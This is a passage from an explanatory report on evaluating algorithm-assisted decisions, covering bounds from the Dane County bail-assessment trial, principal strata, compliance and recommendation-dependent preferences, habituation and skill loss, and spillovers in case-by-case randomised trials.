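The 943 control cases are much like baseline data, so they provide a test of what a court could have learned without a randomised trial. If advice moves decisions only towards the recommendation (A), it cannot change a decision where A already equals the unassisted decision (D0). Only the 284 disagreements (30.1% of cases) could then change, so the error rate could rise or fall by at most 30.1 percentage points.

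The 195 disagreements with recorded outcomes narrow the range somewhat, because cash bail would have corrected a mistake in some of these cases and created one in the rest. The range would still include zero, as worst-case bounds on the effect of advice always do.

When judges saw the advice, they disagreed with it in 24.5% of cases. Under the same two assumptions, seeing the advice changed about 5.6% of decisions. Each change either removed an error or added one, so the error rate can't have changed by more than about 5.6 percentage points. Calculating this limit requires no outcome data.

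The range from −5.6 to +5.6 is 11.2 points wide, while the trial's own interval, which uses the outcomes but not the two assumptions, is about 14 points wide. This comparison makes the cap look a little tighter than it is, because 5.6 is itself an estimate with a 95% interval from 1.6 to 9.7. Even so, in a trial of this size, knowing how many decisions changed limits the effect about as much as years of outcome data do.

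The cap also casts doubt on the estimated rise of 4.2 points. If 5.6% of decisions changed and errors rose by 4.2 points, then 4.9% of decisions must have gone from right to wrong and only 0.7% from wrong to right. Judges would have had to follow the tool almost exclusively when it was wrong. Chance is a more likely explanation, though judges may also have sometimes defied the tool, in which case more decisions changed than the agreement figures suggest.

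The same figures give separate compliance rates for the two kinds of advice. When the tool recommended cash bail, the share of people released fell from 56.7% to 48.4%, so judges complied in about 15% of the cases where they would otherwise have released the person. When the tool recommended a signature bond, the share required to pay cash bail fell from 14.9% to 11.4%, so the compliance rate was about 23%.

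An organisation can use this cap before it commits to a full trial. Agreement rates are available as soon as people make their decisions, whereas the Dane County trial followed cases for two years after the last one entered. Suppose a firm would buy a tool only if it prevented at least 10 errors per 100 decisions. If a short randomised pilot shows clearly that advice changes far fewer than 10 decisions in 100, the firm can reject the tool without a full trial, provided it accepts the two assumptions. If advice changes 20 in 100, the firm still has to find out whether those changes prevent enough errors.

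### Bounds for the algorithm acting alone

A court might also ask how the tool would do if it replaced the judge. No arm of the trial tests this, but the software computed a recommendation for every case, so the researchers know what the tool would have decided. Splitting the invented trial by recommendation shows how far that gets them:

| Recommendation | Judge's decision and result | Without advice | With advice |
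|---|---|---|---|
| Release (700 per arm) | Released and missed court | 90 | 96 |
| | Released and appeared | 510 | 534 |
| | Cash bail | 100 | 70 |
| Cash bail (300 per arm) | Released and missed court | 60 | 39 |
| | Released and appeared | 90 | 71 |
| | Cash bail | 150 | 190 |

The tool's recommendations differ from the unassisted judge's decisions for 250 people. The judge released 150 of them whom the tool would have required to pay bail, and their outcomes are on record. For these 150, the tool would have corrected 60 errors and made 90 new ones, a net increase of 30.

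The judge required bail from the other 100, whom the tool would have released. We can't tell from the control arm alone how many of them would have appeared in court if released. The number could be anywhere from 0 to 100, so the tool could have made anywhere from 130 more errors than the judge to 70 fewer.

The second arm narrows this because judges who saw the advice released more of the 700 people the tool would release. Their releases showed that at least 96 of the 700 would miss court and at least 534 would appear. Because people were assigned to the arms at random, the same should be true of the 700 in the control arm. The judge there released only 90 who missed court and 510 who appeared, so of the 100 she did not release, at least 6 would have missed court and at least 24 would have appeared.

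The tool would therefore have made between 88 fewer and 52 more errors on these 100 people. Adding the 30 from the other group gives a range from 58 fewer errors to 82 more. The range is now 140 wide instead of 200, but we still can't tell whether the tool is better than the judge. Ben-Michael and colleagues prove that bounds of this kind are sharp. The bounds are narrowest when judges in at least one arm release nearly everyone the tool would release, because few outcomes are then missing.

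In Dane County the bounds are more informative. With new criminal activity as the outcome, Shin's estimates imply the following:

| Error | Tool alone compared with the unassisted judge (percentage points) | Tool alone compared with the judge who saw the assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Release followed by new criminal activity | −4.0 to +2.0 | −5.8 to +0.2 |
| Unnecessary cash bail | +6.7 to +12.7 | +4.2 to +10.2 |
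| Either error | +2.7 to +14.7 | −1.6 to +10.4 |

These ranges leave out sampling error. Once Ben-Michael and colleagues allow for it, the tool alone still requires significantly more unnecessary bail than the unassisted judge, but its overall error rate is not significantly higher. The tool becomes significantly worse if an unnecessary bail requirement counts at least 1.78 times as much as a release followed by new criminal activity. The threshold is 1.63 for failure to appear and 0.35 for new violent crime. They tried weights from 0.01 to 100 and never found the tool significantly better.

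This seems to contradict what Angelova and colleagues found in another city, but their algorithm released the same number of people as the judges. The Dane County tool recommended cash bail for about 36% of arrestees, while unassisted judges required it from 25%. Much of the extra unnecessary bail may come from the tool's cutoff, and a more lenient cutoff on the same scores might do better. Researchers could check this with the trial data, because the method works for any rule that depends only on recorded features.

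Ben-Michael and colleagues used this flexibility to test a language model, Llama 3, without using it in court. They gave it the facts used in the assessment and asked it to act as a Dane County judge. It would have required unnecessary bail much more often than the human judges did, for all three outcomes and in every group by race and sex. Mistaken releases generally did not differ significantly. Llama 3 dates from 2024 and was given only a short list of facts, so this is poor evidence about current models, particularly ones given the police report. A court could test a newer model on the same trial data without running another trial.

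### Judging decisions by both potential outcomes

All the error rates so far depend on what a person would do if released. They count cash bail as correct for everyone who would commit a new crime after release, including people who would do the same after paying. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, which Imai and co-authors published in its journal version in 2023, takes both potential outcomes into account. It sorts arrestees into groups called principal strata:

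| Group | If released on a signature bond | If required to pay cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | No misconduct | No misconduct |
| Preventable | Misconduct | No misconduct |
| Risky | Misconduct | Misconduct |

The researchers then ask how the assessment changes decisions within each group. Ideally, the assessment would lead to more cash bail for preventable cases and less for safe ones. For risky cases, bail prevents nothing, so the right decision depends on the court's other aims.

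This is closer to what a court wants to know, but it requires stronger assumptions than the comparison of error rates. The table has no row for people who would misbehave only if the court required bail, such as someone who loses a job while in jail and then turns to theft, because the analysis has to assume there are none.

The analysis also has to infer which group each person belongs to, because the records don't show it. Someone who commits a crime on a signature bond could be preventable or risky, and someone who pays bail and stays out of trouble could be safe or preventable. To get single estimates, the researchers assume ignorable selection, meaning that among people with the same recorded features, who gets bail is unrelated to which group they belong to. The lottery doesn't guarantee this, because it randomised which judges saw the assessment, not who got bail.

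The assumption is doubtful in Dane County, because judges there also read a police officer's sworn account of the arrest and might hear from the defence attorney about the person's job and family. *Triage Score* (2026) describes a similar trial in four Utah counties, where the assumption is more plausible. Judges there made the first bail decision from files in an online system, without a hearing, and the researchers could see everything the judges saw.

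Griffin and colleagues estimate that only about 5% of arrestees in Dane County would misbehave on a signature bond but not if they had to pay bail. For the other 95%, the judge's decision makes no difference to misconduct. If that is right, even perfect advice could not have lowered the rate of misconduct by more than about 5 points, and a tool could prevent many errors of the kind Ben-Michael and colleagues count without preventing much misconduct. Griffin and colleagues offer this as one likely explanation for the trial's null result. The other is that the scores predicted behaviour poorly, since people with high scores for failing to appear missed court only slightly more often than people with low ones.

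A hiring firm can ignore principal strata as long as its score measures only how its own hires turn out. A hospital may need to consider them, because it would learn from a trial whether advice leads to more recoveries, but not which patients recovered because of the treatment.

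## How responses change with the tool and with repeated use

Most of the calculations from baseline data treat the manager's habits as fixed. They assume that she decides as she always did unless the tool changes her mind, and that her compliance ratio is the same on the first day and a year later. Either assumption can fail, and the failure can widen a bound, shift it, or leave it unjustified.

### Decisions made without advice

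The tool gives no advice on 400 applicants in the first batch. Without the tool, the manager hired 150 of them, 110 good and 40 bad, and rejected 250. If her decisions on these 400 with the tool in use could differ without limit from her unassisted ones, her total could change by anywhere from −360 to +290. The lower extreme occurs if she rejects the 110 good hires and hires the 250 she had rejected, all of whom fail. By comparison, advising against 100 of her hires could change the total by −40 to +60.

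A much smaller change in her habits could turn a guaranteed gain into a loss. Suppose she reverses 5% of her decisions about the 400, which is 20 people. Each reversal raises or lowers her total by 1, so the bound widens by 20 at each end. If κ is at least 1 and she follows at least 30% of the advice against the 100 hires, that advice is certain to raise her total by at least 6, but with the 20 reversals her total could fall by as much as 14.

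If her own decisions are on average no worse than before, as McLaughlin and Spiess assume, the floor of 6 stands and only the upper end of the range is uncertain. They reason that the absence of advice can itself be informative. In the first batch she would learn little from it, because 73% of her hires without advice did well, compared with 70% of all her hires. But suppose the firm switches off the "hire" advice because it can't check it. The tool now gives no advice on 300 of her past hires, of whom 80% did well, so no advice has become a mildly good sign. She may start hiring people she would once have rejected, and the range of −40 to +60 for the reduced tool was calculated on the assumption that she wouldn't.

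People may also put in less effort when they use an algorithm. Dell'Acqua (2022), in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, models people who pay less attention as an algorithm improves, so that a better algorithm can lead to worse joint decisions. Dell'Acqua based a field experiment on these predictions, in which 181 professional recruiters each reviewed 44 résumés. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, cite this work as evidence that the loss of effort can be large, but found only a small effect themselves. Their online participants judged whether statements were true after seeing a probability from GPT-4o. Participants put in less effort when the AI was confident, but this hardly reduced the quality of their own information. People on a short paid task may have less opportunity to reduce their effort than recruiters who use a tool every day.

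### When the response depends on the whole rule

The original tool recommends hiring 300 people in the first batch. The manager had hired half of them, and 87% of those did well, so "hire" is an informative recommendation. If the firm replaces the tool with one that recommends hiring all 1,000 applicants, those 300 people get the same recommendation, but it no longer distinguishes them from anyone else. If the manager followed the original tool for 30% of the people she would have rejected, she might follow the new one for none.

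McLaughlin and Spiess write compliance and active decisions as C_f and A_f to show that they depend on the rule f. Their invariance assumption removes this dependence:

(A_f, C_f) = (A_f′, C_f′) for any two rules f and f′

Under this assumption, the manager would keep following "hire" advice for the same people after the switch. This is hard to believe if the new tool recommends everybody, but more plausible if the two tools differ only slightly.

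A worst-case bound for one tool does not need invariance, because it allows every pattern of compliance. Invariance matters when a firm borrows κ from another tool. Subjects in the hiring game had a κ of about 3.4 with one kind of advice and 1.45 with another. For "do not hire" advice in the second batch, the break-even value is 1.5, so a κ of 3.4 rules out a loss, while a κ of 1.45 allows a loss of about 8. If the firm borrows the wrong figure, its guarantee does not hold, and it cannot detect the error from its own records.

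The evidence on invariance is mixed. In the hiring game, a rule that combined the best-performing advice for each type of applicant scored at least 2.8 points below its forecast. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky had more success with a related assumption, that a person's chance of being right depends on the probability the AI shows and not on the policy for when to show it. They measured this relationship in one experiment and used it to predict accuracy under five policies in another. All five predictions were within 1.6 percentage points of the observed accuracy.

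The difference probably arises because a well-calibrated "70% likely to be true" means the same under any policy, whereas the meaning of "hire" depends on how freely the tool gives that advice. The assumption also let the researchers estimate the results with a better AI, GPT-5.6 Sol, without recruiting more participants. The best division of labour would still leave some cases to people, but it would be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone.

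### When advice changes how a mistake feels

Advice can change a decision without changing what the person believes. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) studies a decision-maker who suffers more from a mistake if she made it against a recommendation. She might face an audit or feel worse about the mistake. The idea that she would feel worse comes from prospect theory, in which people weigh losses from a reference point more heavily than gains; here, the recommendation sets the reference point.

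In the notation used earlier, a bad hire costs the firm cB and losing a good applicant costs it cG. A manager who shares the firm's aims hires anyone whose chance of failure is at most cG / (cG + cB). If a bad hire made against advice costs her an extra Δ personally, she overrides "do not hire" advice only when the chance of failure is at most

cG / (cG + cB + Δ)

Return to the version of the second batch in which she is confident about 300 of her hires, of whom 70% succeed, and doubtful about the other 300, of whom 50% succeed. Both costs are 1, and the advice tells her nothing new:

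| Extra personal cost (Δ) | Highest chance of failure she accepts against advice | Hires she drops | Change in the total | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | None | 0 | – |
| 1 | 33% | The doubtful 300 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 25% | All 600 | −120 | 1 |

Pressure to follow the advice raises a manager's compliance rate and lowers her compliance ratio, so high compliance is not reassuring if people are afraid to overrule the tool. The worst-case range of −360 to +240 still holds, because it already includes a manager who drops everyone. But a guarantee that relies on a κ of 1.5 fails once the pressure is strong enough.

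The pressure to follow advice probably depends on what the advice is. McLaughlin and Spiess point out that a manager who hires someone against advice may have to explain herself if the hire fails, while nobody finds out if she rejects a good applicant. Caution therefore makes her more likely to follow advice not to hire than advice to hire.

They prove that in some settings every possible recommendation rule is worse than giving no advice. They propose giving the distorting recommendation less often and withholding advice when the algorithm is least sure. Without a recommendation, the manager faces no extra penalty for an error, so she can act on what she knows. If withholding advice carries no penalty of its own, there is always a rule that does at least as well as both the person alone and the algorithm alone. Withholding can help even when the tool normally displays a full risk score,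 although hiding middling scores gives the manager strictly less information.

The fact-checking experiment suggests the opposite. For every statement left to people, the best policy was to show them the AI's full assessment. But the participants had no supervisor to answer to, so this result is weak evidence about how a doctor who fears a malpractice claim would respond.

### When people do the opposite

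Monotonicity, the assumption that advice only moves decisions towards the recommendation, fails if people defy the tool. McLaughlin and Spiess note that it can also fail when a tool gives recommendations only for weak candidates. Users might then treat any recommendation as a warning, so even a "hire" recommendation could lead them to reject someone they would have hired without one.

Defiance widens the worst-case bound by adding decisions that the advice can change. The range of −360 to +240 for "do not hire" advice in the second batch covers only the manager's 600 hires. If the advice might also provoke her into hiring up to 20 of the 400 people she rejected, the range becomes −380 to +260. Guarantees based on κ do not account for such cases, so the firm would have to subtract up to 20 from them.

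Defiance also distorts agreement rates. Suppose the advice turns 100 hires into rejections and 40 rejections into hires. The number of rejections rises from 400 to 460, so only 60 decisions appear to have changed when 140 did. If we used agreement rates to calculate an upper limit on the effect of advice, as was done for the Dane County trial, the limit would then be too low.

Wang and Baiocchi call a decision contrarian if it would match the recommendation when the recommendation is hidden but not when it is shown. A trial can prove that such decisions exist only if, in some group of cases, they outnumber the decisions that would match only when the recommendation is shown. In that group, people would agree with the recommendation less often when they could see it.

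### Four effects of repeated use

Trials usually ask whether people decide better with a tool than without it. Wang and Baiocchi's July 2026 paper splits this question by comparing people with different histories at the same point in time. Suppose the hiring manager's totals for 1,000 applicants like those in the second batch would be as follows:

| History with the tool | Total |
|---|---|
| Has never seen advice | 120 |
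| Sees advice for the first time | 192 |
| Has always had advice and still has it | 120 |
| Has always had advice, but not for these applicants | 100 |

The four effects are differences between these totals:

- *Immediate effect*: first-time advice compared with no advice ever, or +72.
- *Habituation effect*: long-standing advice compared with first-time advice, or −72.
- *Global effect*: long-standing advice compared with no advice ever, or 0. It is always the sum of the immediate and habituation effects.
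- *Skilling effect*: decisions after losing the tool compared with those of someone who never had it, or −20.

The tool helped at first, and retraining might restore the benefit, but a firm that measured only the global effect would conclude that the tool was useless. The manager could have started out following the advice on 60% of her mistakes and 20% of her good hires, then grown less critical, raising the second figure to 40%. Her κ would have fallen from 3 to 1.5, and the gain of 72 would have disappeared. A guarantee based on a κ of 3 would have held in the first month but no longer applied by the end.

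Few trials test for such changes. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials published between January 2023 and June 2026. In all of them, some people used an algorithm more than once, but only 51 (18.6%) tested whether its effect changed with exposure or lingered after its removal. The count is approximate, because an AI research tool did the searching and screening and one researcher checked the extracted data, but the gap is too large to be explained by a few misclassified trials.

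### Evidence of fading skill

The most discussed field evidence comes from four Polish endoscopy centres. Budzyń and co-authors compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after their centres introduced it. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, the doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of procedures before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648). The 95% interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

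The fall in detection may not reflect a loss of skill. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) collects the objections that the two groups of patients differed in ways that affect detection, and that the researchers did not report how long doctors took to withdraw the scope, which is when they look for growths. The number of adenomas found per procedure and the detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly.

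Experiments avoid the problem of changing patients, but they cover much shorter periods. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which some participants had an AI for 12 problems and then had it taken away. They solved more problems than the control group and gave up less often while they had the AI, but solved fewer and skipped more once it was gone. More people seem to have dropped out of the control group in the first experiment, which could have exaggerated the gap, so the researchers designed a second experiment to address this.

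In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solving logic puzzles asked an AI for help more often when asking had little downside. Those who asked did worse than those who didn't once the AI was removed, though they may have been weaker solvers to begin with. In the study's model, later skill is more closely linked to how much people kept reasoning independently than to how often they asked for help.

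Reliance on AI is growing. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) reports a three-wave survey in which the share of respondents who regarded using AI for regular work as normal rose from 19.0% to 65.2%. This is a measure of habit, so the increase is not evidence that respondents lost ability.

A known loss of skill lowers a bound computed from baseline data by the number of extra errors. If the manager came to make 6 more errors per 100 in the 400 first-batch cases without advice, her total would fall by 24. The range of −40 to +60 would become −64 to +36, and the guaranteed gain of 6 would become a possible loss of 18. If the firm doesn't know the size of the loss, it has to lower the bottom of the range by the largest loss it considers plausible.

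### Spillovers between cases in a trial

A trial that randomises case by case gives each person some cases with advice and some without. If seeing advice in one case affects how she decides another, the trial measures her response to that mixture rather than to a tool that is always on. Raji and Liu, in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, consider three ways this could happen. People may take advice more seriously when they see it constantly, follow fewer high-risk warnings when there are too many to act on, or lose trust after seeing the tool make mistakes.

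Suppose a judge would impose cash bail in 30 more cases per 100 if she always followed the tool. When she disagrees with its advice, she follows it 40% of the time if she sees advice in half of her cases, and 60% of the time if she sees it in all of them. A case-by-case trial that showed her the advice in half of her cases would measure an increase of 12 cases per 100, but full adoption would produce an increase of 18. If seeing advice more often made her less likely to follow it, the trial would overstate the effect instead.

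Researchers on the Dane County trial tested for spillovers and found no significant sign of them. Raji and Liu point out that the test could detect an effect of the order of cases but not of the share that came with advice, because it reshuffled which cases had advice and kept the share the same. When they varied how much advice each judge saw in simulations based on the trial's data, the estimated effect on decisions changed by up to a factor of ten for some groups of arrestees. The simulations assume how judges behave, so they show only how large the error in the trial could have been.

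Wang and Baiocchi extend the analysis from decisions to outcomes. The next table applies their formulas to a long trial that shows advice in half of cases, from an algorithm that is right 80% of the time. Past experience can change a person's chance of following advice by up to 20 percentage points:

| How behaviour changes | Error in the trial's estimate of the global effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
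| People follow advice more often, right or wrong | 6 points too low |
| People follow advice less often after seeing it fail | 1.2 points too high |
| People get better at telling good advice from bad | 10 points too low |

All three models leave out skill loss, which would make a tool look better than it is. In the hiring example, a manager who has always had advice scores 120 with it and 100 without it. She would also have scored 120 if the firm had never bought the tool, so the true gain is zero, but comparing her scores with and without advice suggests a gain of 20.

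Wang and Baiocchi propose randomising people instead of cases, in what they call a stepped double wedge. Some people always have the tool, some never do, and others either gain or lose it at staggered dates. At any date, the firm can then compare new users, long-standing users, people who have just lost the tool and people who never had it, which gives all four effects.

The design needs many decision-makers. Even its simplest form requires two per time period. In simulations where people gradually came to follow advice more often, it needed about 175 decision-makers to estimate the average global effect more accurately than case-by-case randomisation when past exposure had a strong influence, and about 3,700 when it had a weak one. The median trial in the review had 89. An organisation that wants only the global effect can estimate it more efficiently by giving half its people the tool throughout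 and the other half no tool. A firm with a single hiring manager can't use either design. It could switch her tool on and off for months at a time, but it would have to assume that the applicants and her own experience had not changed between periods.
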